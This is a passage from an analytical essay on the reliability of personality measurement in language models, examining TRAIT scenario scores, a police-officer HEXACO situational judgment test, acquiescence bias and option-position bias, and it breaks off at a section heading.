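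Models A and B both give one answer in three scenarios and the other in two, so counting splits doesn't distinguish them. But A changes its answer to match people's, while B gives the opposite answer to theirs in every scenario. Model C gives the same answer in all five scenarios and is wrong in three of them, because it doesn't respond to the differences between them.

A problem like Model C's seems to occur in practice. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that models share a tendency to encourage emotional expression where people favour composure. A model with this tendency could look very reliable across scenarios about emotion regulation because it shows the same fault in each one.

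The study sampled 20 responses per scenario from each of 25 models at temperature 1. The models wrote free-form advice that had to commit to one action, and Gemini 3 Flash matched each response to one of the two possible actions. Where people strongly agreed on an action, even some frontier models leaned toward the other one in 15 to 20% of scenarios. Smaller models often did no better than chance.

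Context explains some of the variation in the stronger models' answers. These models usually recommend whichever action people favour, High or Low, which a model with a fixed lean could not do. Their wrong answers, on 15 to 20% of scenarios, are harder to attribute to sensitivity to context, because nearly all the people who read the same scenarios disagreed with those answers.

But with only ten people, at least eight will agree on a scenario 11% of the time by chance, even if the population is evenly divided on it. The researchers therefore also report results for stricter thresholds, including complete agreement, which would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time.

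Even on scenarios where people were evenly divided, an average of more than 91% of a model's 20 responses gave the same answer, whereas 20 coin flips would average 59%. At that rate, two responses from one model to the same scenario would disagree at most about 17% of the time, much less than the 39% for TRAIT's Big Five siblings. The tests and models differ, but this suggests that random sampling isn't the main reason why siblings disagree.

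Different models also tended to choose the same action. When ten models from different families each responded once, average agreement never fell below 83%, compared with 62% for ten coin flips. Independent errors would not produce this much agreement, so the models must be reacting to something they all detect in the scenario. But their shared reaction could come from a preference for cautious advice as easily as from the trait.

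If all ten people choose the High action, the situation has probably determined the answer, and the scenario can't distinguish an outgoing person from a reserved one. Personality could make a difference in scenarios that divide people, but there the human answers don't show which choice is sensible. A good test of a trait would use consensus scenarios to check that a model understands the situation, then check whether its answers lean the same way across the scenarios from the same statement that divide people. STAR's 16 scenarios per statement suit this analysis well.

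### What a thousand scenarios buy

Although siblings barely agree, TRAIT's trait scores are precise, because the differences between scenarios average out. For n independent scenarios, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When p is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points for 10 scenarios and 1.6 for 1,000. This is how far the score would typically move if GPT-4 wrote a new set of scenarios in the same way. Running the same ten scenarios a hundred times each would not reduce it to 1.6 points, because the score would still depend on which ten scenarios the test included.

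Scenarios from the same description may be partly redundant, in which case they count for less. If groups of m siblings have a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent scenarios is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

TRAIT has 1,000 scenarios, in groups of five written from the same item. If answers within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the test would be as precise as one with about 455 independent scenarios (1,000 / 2.2), and the standard error would rise to 2.3 points. If answers within a group always agreed, the test would be only as precise as one with 200 independent scenarios, and the standard error would be 3.5 points. The correlation in the published results is close to zero, so the test is nearly as precise as one with 1,000 independent scenarios. This low agreement makes the average more precise, but it also makes it doubtful whether scenarios from the same item measure the same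 thing.

Larger groups could matter more. Each trait's 1,000 scenarios come from about nine questionnaire statements, or roughly 110 scenarios per statement. With groups this large, a correlation of 0.02 between scenarios from the same statement would make the 1,000 scenarios as informative as about 310 independent ones and raise the standard error to 2.8 points. The estimates above are not precise enough to rule out a correlation that small.

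Whether this precision is useful depends on how far apart the models are. With the lettered instruction, GPT-4 scored 33.7 on extraversion and Llama2-7B, which was not trained as an assistant, scored 56.3. If each model had answered its own sample of 1,000 scenarios, the difference of 22.6 points would have a standard error of 2.2 points. With ten scenarios each, the standard error would be 22 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish the two models.

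The 2.1-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is about one standard error, even with 1,000 scenarios. Giving both models the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise, because the scenarios they answer alike cancel out. If they chose different levels in 20% of cases, the standard error of the difference would fall to 1.4 points. Which model scores higher also depends on the instruction.

If scenario tests weren't longer than questionnaires, they could easily give less precise scores. Suppose a model's ratings of nine statements have a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, which is 25% of its range. The standard error of the score is then 25% / √9, or about 8%. If the model is equally likely to answer High or Low, nine scenarios would give a standard error of 17%. It would take 36 scenarios to match the nine ratings, because a High or Low answer doesn't record how strongly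 the model leans.

A precise average also doesn't show that the scenarios measure the same trait. A thousand unrelated yes-or-no questions would give each model a precise percentage of "Yes" answers too. The average could also reflect how the options are worded. If High options usually sound enthusiastic and Low options restrained, as in the printed extraversion set, a model that tends to choose restrained language will get a low extraversion score. Another thousand scenarios written in the same style will reproduce that score.

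## Repeated sampling: the police-officer situational judgment test

Yost and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that scenario scores stay stable when the same test is repeated. They had synthetic police officers answer the same scenarios five times, and the officers' trait scores hardly changed. But this stability comes largely from averaging over hundreds of scenarios, and single answers probably changed quite often. The researchers report no comparable figures for their self-description questionnaire, so the results don't show which kind of test is more stable.

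### Six actions, one for each trait

The test began with 20 scenarios written by psychologists. In one, an officer answers an alarm at a closed shop and finds a door pried open. Under the guidelines, the officer should wait for backup, which is several minutes away, but the suspect could escape in that time. Each of the six possible actions represents one HEXACO trait. For example, the extraversion option is to approach the entrance and call out, and the openness option is to move the patrol car so that its lights cover the door.

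GPT-4.1 expanded the 20 scenarios into 4,000 by varying attributes such as threat level, urgency and time of day. It also rewrote options that seemed to express more than one trait. Even experts find this overlap hard to avoid. In the alarm scenario, the honesty-humility and conscientiousness options both have the officer wait outside for backup and differ mainly in motive. A model that switches between them gets different trait scores even though the officer does the same thing.

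GPT-4.1 also wrote the police officer personas. Each persona combines demographic details from US census data, material inspired by a police memoir, and one of eight archetypes, such as the authoritarian "Tough Cop" or the friendly "Reciprocator". The revised 2026 version of the study has about 4 million responses, mainly from Gemma-3-4b-Instruct, a small open model from Google. The software forces every response into a fixed format, so refusals can't appear in the data.

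A persona's trait score is the percentage of scenarios in which it picks that trait's option. The six scores add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls.

### The two stability statistics

Yost and colleagues report a mean Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.003 between runs. This statistic compares two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap. Suppose a persona picks the conscientiousness option in 50% of scenarios in one run and 58% in the next, and the honesty-humility option in the rest. The divergence between the runs is 0.003, so the score can change visibly even when the divergence is very small.

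Like a trait score, the divergence ignores which scenario received which answer, so it can be 0 even if many individual answers change.

The other statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between personas:

ICC = B / (B + W)

The ICC is B / (B + W), where B is the variance between personas and W is the variance between runs of the same persona. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points between personas and 3 points between runs, the ICC is 225 / (225 + 9) = 0.96. If the standard deviation between personas is only 3 points, the ICC falls to 0.5, even though each persona's score is just as stable.

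The reported ICCs range from 0.868 for honesty-humility to 0.992 for agreeableness, so the test reliably distinguishes one persona from another. This is partly a result of the design, because every run repeats the persona's description. A "Tough Cop", for example, receives the same text about discipline and command each time. Like Cronbach's alpha, the ICC can't describe a single unprompted model. The paper does not report how much such a model's own scores vary between runs, which would be the useful figure.

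The ICCs can be converted into that kind of figure for the personas. The standard deviation between runs is the standard deviation between personas multiplied by √(1 − ICC). All columns except the ICC are in percentage points:

| Trait | Average score | SD between personas | ICC | SD between runs | SD between runs, random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 12.3 | 14.6 | 0.992 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
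| Conscientiousness | 56.3 | 21.0 | 0.990 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Emotionality | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.930 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Extraversion | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.958 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Honesty-humility | 21.4 | 5.7 | 0.868 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Openness | 5.2 | 4.0 | 0.944 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Conscientiousness and honesty-humility scores vary by the same amount between runs, about 2.1 points. Conscientiousness has a much higher ICC only because the personas differ more on it.

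### How often single answers changed

The last column of the table shows how much the scores would vary if the personas' answers didn't depend on the scenarios. It assumes that a persona answers each scenario by drawing a trait at random from its own overall mix. For example, a persona that picks conscientiousness 56% of the time overall would have a 56% chance of picking it in every scenario. The variance between runs is then p(1 − p) / n, averaged over personas, where p is the persona's share for the trait and n is the number of scenarios.

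The observed variation is only slightly smaller than this. Random picking would produce ICCs of 0.83 to 0.99, so high ICCs are no evidence that a persona gives the same answer to the same scenario twice.

The same figures suggest that roughly 37% of single answers changed between two runs, compared with 55% for random picks. If the answers within a run are independent, this share is the number of scenarios (300) times the sum of the six variances between runs. The divergence suggests a similar amount of change. The reported value of 0.003 is not far below the 0.004 or so that random picks would give, if the researchers calculated it separately for each persona.

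These estimates depend on the number of scenarios, which has to be inferred. The analysis covered 150,000 combinations of persona and scenario. If it used 500 personas, as another part of the paper does, there were 300 scenarios. This is more plausible than 500 scenarios and 300 personas, which would put the estimated share of changed answers at 61%, higher than random picking would produce.

Yost and colleagues also don't say whether the ICCs describe a single run or the average of five. The difference can be large. In *PTCBENCH*, GPT-4o-mini's ICC was 0.67 for a single measurement and 0.91 for the average. If the police test's 0.868 were for an average of five runs, the single-run value would be 0.57. With 300 scenarios, that would require more variation than picking answers at random would produce, so the published values are probably for single runs.

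### The missing temperature

Agreement between runs would be weak evidence of stability at temperature 0. The paper's appendices give the temperatures used to generate the personas (2.0) and the scenarios (1.5), but not the temperature used for the test answers. The original version calls the evaluation deterministic, and the revised version calls it reproducible.

The answers can't have been fully deterministic, however. For one analysis, the researchers reduced each set of five responses to the most common one, and in 5.3% of cases two or more options tied for first. A tie among five responses requires at least three different options, which greedy decoding would not normally produce. But without knowing the temperature, we can't tell how much randomness the scores withstood.

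The temperature can make a large difference. Suppose that at temperature 1 a persona chooses among three actions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 100%:

| Temperature | Probability of the leading action | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 35% |
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
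| 2 | 47% | 63% |

Over many scenarios like this one, the leading trait's score would match the second column, so two laboratories using different temperatures could each get stable scores and still disagree by 40 points.

The effect of temperature on consistency depends on the model and the task. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) had models rate texts repeatedly at different temperatures. Mistral Large's consistency fell from 0.973 at temperature 0 to 0.828 at 1.5 in one study, and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another, while the GPT models changed little. Rating texts is a different task from choosing a police officer's action, so these figures are only a guide to what might happen in a scenario test.

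They also show that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives the same warning about commercial models run on company servers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists small numerical differences in computation and unannounced model updates among the possible causes, and recommends retesting even at temperature 0.

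A temperature sweep would show how much the scenario scores depend on sampling temperature. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a personality questionnaire at temperatures from 0 upwards and regressed each trait score on temperature. No one appears to have published a temperature sweep for a scenario test of personality.

### What the variance shares mean

Yost and colleagues also divided the variance of the answers into three parts. Differences between scenarios account for 38.9%, average differences between personas for 3.8%, and everything else for 57.3%.

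A persona share of 3.8% seems to conflict with ICCs close to 1, but the two describe different things. The share concerns single answers, whereas the ICC concerns averages over many answers. In the paper's units, the persona variance is 0.090 and the remainder is 1.378. Averaging over 300 scenarios divides the remainder by 300, so the reliability of the average would be

0.090 / (0.090 + 1.378 / 300) = 0.95

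Knowing which officer is answering therefore says little about the next answer, but a great deal about the total after 300.

The shares are doubtful because the researchers seem to have treated trait labels as numbers. Their data code the six traits from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order, starting with agreeableness. Using the average scores in the table above, the variance of these codes is 2.37, close to the paper's total variance of 2.40. If the analysis did use the codes as numbers, a switch from conscientiousness (1) to honesty-humility (4) counted nine times as much as one from agreeableness (0) to conscientiousness. Listing the traits in a different order could then change all three shares.

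The paper argues that the 57.3% is not random noise, because only 5.3% of the sets of five responses were tied, but a low tie rate does not rule out noise. A model that chose at random between two actions would never produce a tie, because five responses cannot split evenly between two actions.

A less extreme example can match the observed tie rate. If a persona picks three actions with probabilities of 55%, 42% and 3%, about 5.4% of its sets of five responses will be tied. Yet two single responses will differ 52% of the time, and the most common answers from two sets will differ nearly half the time. The observed tie rate could also come from much more consistent answers, for example if most sets are unanimous and a few are very mixed, so we can't tell from it how consistent the answers are.

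The researchers are also right that their calculation has no separate term for personas that react differently to the same kind of scenario, so these differences end up in the remainder. For example, a "Tough Cop" might resemble his colleagues when filling in reports and differ from them only under threat. But an estimated 37% of single answers change between runs, compared with 55% for random picks, which suggests that about two thirds of the variation in a persona's answers is sampling noise. Taking the most common of five responses removes some of this noise, but much of it remains when two actions are almost equally likely.

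The existing data could settle the question. When one persona responds to the same scenario five times, differences among the responses can only be sampling noise. Subtracting that noise from the remaining variation would leave the variation that comes from how particular personas respond to particular scenarios. The researchers reduced each set of five responses to a single answer before the analysis, so their analysis could not separate the two.

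They also shuffled the persona labels and found that chance would rarely produce a persona effect as large as the observed one (p = 0.002). This shows that the average differences between personas are real, but not what the remaining variation consists of.

### What more runs can't fix

Repeating a test reduces only the error that changes from run to run. Suppose a model chooses the conscientious action with an average probability of 50%, and this probability varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 35 points. Suppose also that changing the wording of the instruction typically moves the whole score by 5 points. The table shows the typical error from each source, in points:

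| Test | Sampling | Choice of scenarios | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 1 run | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| 20 scenarios, 5 runs | 3.6 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 scenarios, 100 runs | 0.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| 500 scenarios, 1 run | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

(The total is the square root of the sum of the squares.) After 100 runs, the average score is almost perfectly reproducible, but it could easily differ by 9 points from the score that other scenarios and another wording would give. Using 500 scenarios once is more accurate and takes a quarter as many responses, but the error from wording remains, as it does with a longer questionnaire.

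The police test has many scenarios, but they all come from the same 20 templates, so they may be partly redundant in the same way as TRAIT's groups. Running the same test five times can't reveal errors caused by the templates or the instruction.

### Is the test more reliable than self-report?

To support that claim, Yost and colleagues would need the same statistics for both kinds of test. They gave the personas a questionnaire, the HEXACO-100, but report a divergence and an ICC only for the scenarios and for two general benchmarks, EmoBench (emotional intelligence) and TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions). Those benchmarks had ICCs of 0.95 and 0.90, so high ICCs are not unique to the scenarios.

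The questionnaire might well have been as stable between runs as the scenario test. Its honesty-humility scores have a standard deviation of 0.38 between personas on the five-point scale, so an ICC of 0.868 would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.14 between runs. Since the trait has 16 statements, each rating could vary with a standard deviation of about 0.55 points if the ratings varied independently. A model that moved one rating in four up or down by a point would be more stable than this. Questionnaire scores change a great deal when the instructions change, but that is different from variation between identical runs.

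One of the paper's analyses favours the questionnaire, although it did not measure reliability directly. When GPT-4.1 played the officers, its questionnaire answers formed more clearly separated groups than its scenario choices did. The researchers conclude that models reproduce self-reported trait structures more reliably than decision patterns. They see this as a reason to use scenarios, which they consider a more sensitive probe of behaviour, but a more sensitive test is not necessarily more reliable.

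Adding a concrete situation to the prompt can also make scores less reproducible. In *PTCBENCH*, the single-measurement ICC fell from 0.96 to 0.86 for Gemini and from 0.87 to 0.79 for Claude when a situation was included. *PTCBENCH* added the situations to an existing personality assessment, so it did not directly test scenario items. Still, the drop suggests that making a prompt concrete does not by itself prevent scores from varying between runs.

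The paper also does not report whether shuffling the options or paraphrasing the items changes the scores, although the software can do both. Five runs with the options in the same order would not reveal a preference for one position.

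## Response bias: when consistent answers do not reflect a trait

A model can give the same answer every time because it has a stable trait or because it has a habit, such as agreeing with everything or picking the first option. Repeating or paraphrasing the test doesn't distinguish the two. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) estimated that such habits account for most of the difference between models. They did not test written trait scenarios, but a scenario test has the same weakness if the options scored as High usually appear in the same position.

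### Separating the trait from the bias

Many questionnaires include statements that describe the opposite of the trait being measured. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, because agreeing with it indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed item, because agreeing with it indicates less. A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with every statement will accept both.

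Meyer and colleagues describe each answer x, before any reverse scoring, as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the respondent's bias towards one end of the scale, and ε is noise. The key k is 1 for forward items and −1 for reverse ones. Over many items the noise averages out, so the mean answer is θ + b on forward items and 2m − θ + b on reverse items. Four invented respondents on a five-point scale show the difference:

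| Respondent | Trait θ | Bias b | Mean forward answer | Mean reverse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Agrees with everything | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Disagrees with everything | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The anxious and calm respondents differ only in the trait, and the one with the higher forward mean has the lower reverse mean. The other two differ only in bias, and their two means rise and fall together. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means across respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation between the means, ρ, is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. With little noise, the bias accounts for this share of the systematic differences between respondents:

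share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

### Models and people on the same questionnaire

The researchers gave the 300-statement IPIP questionnaire to 56 models, 46 of them open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary. Each model answered every statement in a fresh conversation with greedy decoding. The comparison group was an archive of 20,993 people. These are the correlations between forward and reverse means:

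| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The formula turns these correlations into a bias share of 81 to 90% for the models and 9 to 16% for people. The correlations stay clearly positive without the five models that gave the same number for all 300 statements. Leaving out the reverse-keyed statements that contain a negation hardly changed the result, so poor handling of negation doesn't explain it.

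These percentages describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model. If training made every model equally agreeable, the trait would have no variance and the bias share would be 100%, even though each model really was agreeable. Such uniformity probably doesn't fully explain the large bias share, because the models' estimated trait levels were mostly near the midpoint of the scale, whichever trait the statements measured. We can infer little from a large bias share about whether one model's score would change on another day. The biases were stable within each model, particularly across items of the same kind, so a biased model could still score very consistently from run to run.

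A large bias share does not mean that the questionnaire's trait scores are mostly bias. Neuroticism has 33 forward and 27 reverse items. After reverse scoring, the bias raises scores on the forward items and lowers them on the reverse items, so only (33 − 27) / 60, or a tenth, of it remains in the average. If all the items were forward, all of the bias would remain. Meyer and colleagues scored the same models on forward items only and then on reverse items only. The two profiles often differed widely, so a researcher could change a model's apparent personality by choosing which items to use.

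Some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement, whereas people usually lean towards agreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of the human bias in surveys. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "Yes" and others "No", including current reasoning models. Researchers therefore can't correct every model's score by the same amount. They need to estimate each model's bias separately, using items on which the bias and the trait favour opposite answers.

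### Does the bias disappear in better models?

Among the open models, those with more parameters were only slightly less biased. The correlations between parameter count and bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, and none was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism.

The proprietary models' bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. They all look worse when Meyer and colleagues compare them with the average human profile. But averaging thousands of people's answers cancels out opposing tendencies to agree or disagree, so the average profile is less biased than a typical person. The comparison with individuals seems fairer, since each model is also a single respondent.

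The ten proprietary models include Claude, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2 models from the spring of 2026. Ten models are too few to estimate their bias share separately, and the 81 to 90% figure applies mostly to smaller open models, half of which have about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer.

### Why high reliability can be a bad sign

The second part of the experiment covers 29 instruments, each measuring one trait or facet: the five IPIP traits and 24 measures of risk preference, which 1,507 people had also taken. For each instrument, the researchers compared response orthogonality, the proportion of items on which trait and bias favour opposite answers, with the average correlation between items after reverse scoring. The best value for orthogonality is 50%, because the bias always adds to the score at 0% and always subtracts from it at 100%, and in both cases it can't be separated from the trait.

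The correlation between orthogonality and apparent consistency was −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people. When the models took instruments with few or no reverse items, the average inter-item correlation was 0.61 and Cronbach's alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would accept as good. On balanced instruments, the inter-item correlation fell to about zero, and one alpha was −0.52. People's answers to different items correlated less than the models' did on instruments with few or no reverse items, and more on balanced ones.

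The response model explains this pattern. Suppose that trait differences account for 10% of the variance in each answer, bias for 50% and noise for 40%. Two items keyed in the same direction then correlate at 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and two items keyed in opposite directions correlate at 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The same respondents would produce these results:

| Test | Average inter-item correlation | Alpha |
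|---|---|---|
| 10 items, all forward | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 10 items, half reversed | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 60 items, half reversed | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The alpha of 0.94 mostly reflects the bias. The 0.86 measures how well the test distinguishes trait levels, because the bias cancels in a balanced score. So a test can be reliable despite a strong bias, but it has to be balanced and probably long.

The relationship held in all ten ways of running the test, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. These variations included showing the model its earlier answers, reading token probabilities, and reversing the answer scale. Reversing the scale on every item doesn't help separate trait from bias, because a preference for one end of the scale then favours the other pole throughout. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it on only half the items, which might separate the two without new statements, but they haven't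 tested this.

Many of the 29 instruments are facets of the same questionnaire, so their results are not independent. Balanced and one-sided instruments also differ in subject, but the relationship was not nearly as strong when people answered the same instruments, so subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the models' results.

### Behavioural tasks

Meyer and colleagues found that models were no less biased on behavioural tasks than on self-descriptions, which suggests that using concrete choices does not solve the problem. Both kinds of test showed the same relationship between orthogonality and consistency, and the researchers judge the behavioural tasks, if anything, more sensitive to response bias.

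The evidence that behavioural tasks are worse is limited. Only three of the 24 risk instruments in the main analysis are behavioural tasks: choices between gambles with stated odds, a set of lotteries, and a price list in which the terms of the gambles change step by step. In the first, the key coincides with whether the gambles involve gains or losses, so a model that avoids risk when it can win and seeks it when it can lose would appear to be following the labels. In the lotteries, people saw the options in random order but the models saw them in a fixed order.

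The researchers also report a larger average bias on the risk instruments (0.51) than on personality (0.30). Seven of the nine risk instruments in that average are questionnaires, so this isn't a comparison of behaviour with self-report.

Unlike a written scenario, a gamble consists of a few numbers, and small models may choose by label because they can't work out which gamble is better. A scenario about a country fair gives a language model much more familiar material. So the experiment shows that asking for a choice instead of a rating doesn't by itself remove the bias, but it doesn't show how large the bias is in scenario tests.

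### When the High option always comes first

In a scenario test, option order plays the same role as forward and reverse keying on a rating scale. If the High option is always A and a model picks A whatever the text says, its trait score is 100 and its answers agree perfectly across all the scenarios written from one source item. Only changing the option order exposes this bias, because every answer then becomes Low.

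If half the scenarios put the High option first, the same model scores 50. This is better, but random or balanced placement has a drawback that the response model for ratings does not capture. A bias on a rating scale can add to the trait, whereas a choice based on position replaces a choice based on content. Consider two models that pick the High option in 80% of the scenarios they answer by content:

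| Share of scenarios answered by position | Calculation | Trait score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 80 | 77 |
| 40% | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 | 68 |

The models have the same lean, but their scores differ by 9 points. Random option order, which Popa and colleagues used, therefore stops a position preference from consistently raising or lowering scores, but the preference still pulls them towards 50. Presenting each scenario in both orders would show which answers depend on position.

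The Inspect Evals rerun of TRAIT did not shuffle the answer options, and the sample prompt lists both High options before both Low ones. If every item has this layout, a model that tends to pick earlier options will score too high on all eight traits, or too low if it tends to pick later ones.

Claude 3 Opus's scores fell on seven traits between the original experiment and the rerun, and stayed at zero on the eighth. Agreeableness and neuroticism both fell, although they are nearly opposite qualities in an assistant. A preference for later options would explain this more naturally than a change in personality. GPT-4's scores moved in both directions, mostly towards 50, so its changes need another explanation. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the pattern in Claude's scores is only suggestive.

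The same problem would be harder to notice in the police-officer test, where each of six options represents a different trait. If the options were always in the same order, a preference for the first position would look exactly like a preference for the trait listed first.

### Averaging over two arrangements

Lee and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging each option's probability over TRAIT's two arrangements, one with the High options at A and C and the other with them at B and D. They count the option with the highest average as the model's choice.

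Take a model that almost always picks A but has a very slight preference for meeting the artists at the country fair over visiting the food stalls. If neighbouring options swap places, its probabilities might look like this:

| Option | Level | First arrangement | Second arrangement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the artists | High | A: 0.97 | B: 0.02 | 0.495 |
| Visit the food stalls | Low | B: 0.01 | A: 0.96 | 0.485 |
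| Join the workshop | High | C: 0.01 | D: 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Watch the main stage | Low | D: 0.01 | C: 0.01 | 0.010 |

Without the slight preference, artists and food stalls would tie at 0.49. The preference for A has cancelled out, and the answer is High because of a difference of one percentage point.

This is a sensible way to recover information that the bias hides, but the score no longer describes what the model would usually do. The model would pick A at least 96% of the time in either arrangement, so a user would receive High advice in the first and Low advice in the second. If it had the same slight preference in all 1,000 openness scenarios, its trait score would be 100, the same as that of a model that chose High options almost every time in both arrangements.

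The averaged score can therefore be stable and free of a simple position bias even when position mostly determines the underlying answers. Researchers could show this by publishing the score for each arrangement separately. If a model scores 70 when the High options are at A and C and 40 when they are at B and D, its lean is the average, 55, and its bias toward A and C is half the difference, which moves the score 15 points in either direction. The same calculation applies to the two kinds of questionnaire item.

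Some of the models tested in TRAIT must have had a strong position preference. Under the third instruction, reordering the options changed 73.8% of Gemma-2B-it's answers and 71.4% of Mistral-7B-sft's. Random inconsistency can't produce more than 50% disagreement, so the models were often choosing from the same pair of positions in both orders.

### Two of the 24 possible orders

Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, but TRAIT uses only two. In the example, the artists and the food stalls each appear once at A and once at B, while the workshop and the main stage appear only at C and D. For a model that strongly prefers A, the test therefore compares only two of the four options. The two orders still balance High against Low, but the result can depend on which High option and which Low option GPT-4 wrote first.

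Four orders are enough to put every option in every position once. With the options numbered 1 to 4, one such set is 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132. In this set, each option also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which balances the effect of reading one option right after another. TRAIT's 8,000 scenarios would need 32,000 prompts with four orders, compared with 16,000 for two and 192,000 for all 24. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure of inconsistency over all orders and a way to reuse computation between them, so running all 24 may take less computation than the number of prompts suggests.

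Changing the order of the options doesn't show whether a model prefers the first position or the letter A, because the first option in TRAIT is always labelled A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same limitation in its own test, where some models avoided option D. The distinction hardly matters for cancelling the bias, since each option that moves to A gains both advantages, but it does matter for predicting how the model will behave with other labels or an unlabelled list. Researchers could separate the two preferences by printing the letters out of order, for example with C in front of the first option.

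Another approach is to give every option the same label, so that labels can't influence the choice. In *ABCD* (2026), Nowak, Cadet and Chin did this, had the model answer with the option's text, and matched each reply to the option closest in meaning. Across several benchmarks, this cut the variance in accuracy between option orders to a third, with little loss of average accuracy. The method could suit scenario tests. It might confuse two High options with similar wording, but this would not change the trait score because both count as High.

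### Position bias in newer models

The TRAIT models are old, and position bias has since become weaker in many settings. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every question in a knowledge test at A, then at B, C and D, and compared accuracy. The table shows the gap between the best and worst positions in percentage points, for English questions without worked examples:

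| Model | Direct answer | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap shrinks with model size less consistently than the researchers suggest. When answering directly, Qwen3-8B had a gap of only 6.6 points, about half that of the larger Qwen3-235B. The language of the test also matters. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, even when it was told to think step by step. Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to position bias.

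Trait scenarios could show larger effects than these. A model that knows the capital of France has a strong reason to pick it wherever it appears among the options, but the country fair scenario has no correct answer. When two recommendations seem about equally good, even a weak preference for option A can decide between them. So although the results on knowledge questions suggest that newer models have weaker position preferences, they don't show how many trait answers those preferences still determine.

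Reasoning also makes TRAIT's remedy harder to apply. The remedy averages label probabilities taken immediately after the question, before any reasoning. A model that reasons first usually ends with one nearly certain letter. If it chooses High in one order and Low in the other, the averages are close to a tie, and small differences in the final probabilities are weak evidence of its preferences. Counting such a scenario as half High and reporting how often this happened would be more informative.

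### Biases that move with the option

Changing the order of the options cancels biases toward a position or label, but not biases toward an option's text, which moves with the option. For example, a preference for cautious wording would lower a model's score on the printed extraversion scenarios in all 24 orders. Balancing this bias would require scenarios that word the outgoing action cautiously and the reserved one enthusiastically.

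A preference for socially approved answers is harder still to separate from a trait. On a questionnaire, a model with this preference accepts "I sympathise with others' feelings" and rejects "I insult people", as an agreeable respondent would. In the response model this counts as trait variance, so the 81 to 90% doesn't include it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measures it by giving the same questionnaire with an instruction to answer honestly and then with an instruction to make a good impression. A scenario test can't avoid this bias by shuffling its options, because the considerate action is often both the socially approved answer and the one scored High for agreeableness.

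Researchers can also estimate several sources of variation together instead of removing each one from the test. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) did this with models' ratings of words on 14 scales. They separated the judgements that models share, each model's general bias, and each model's particular reactions to individual words. These particular reactions accounted for 4.8 to 34.0% of the variance. With scenarios, a similar analysis could separate the action most models recommend from a model's preference for options in certain positions and its tendency to choose High options. It would need many models, several option orders, and scenarios in which the High option is not always the most sensible advice.

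## Studies that give the same models both kinds of item

A direct test of the claim would give the same models scenarios and self-descriptions for the same traits, then calculate the same reliability figures for both. Several groups have given models both kinds of item, but most were testing whether the two agree, so their results show how far the scores differ and only occasionally how stable each one is.

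### What a gap between two scores can show

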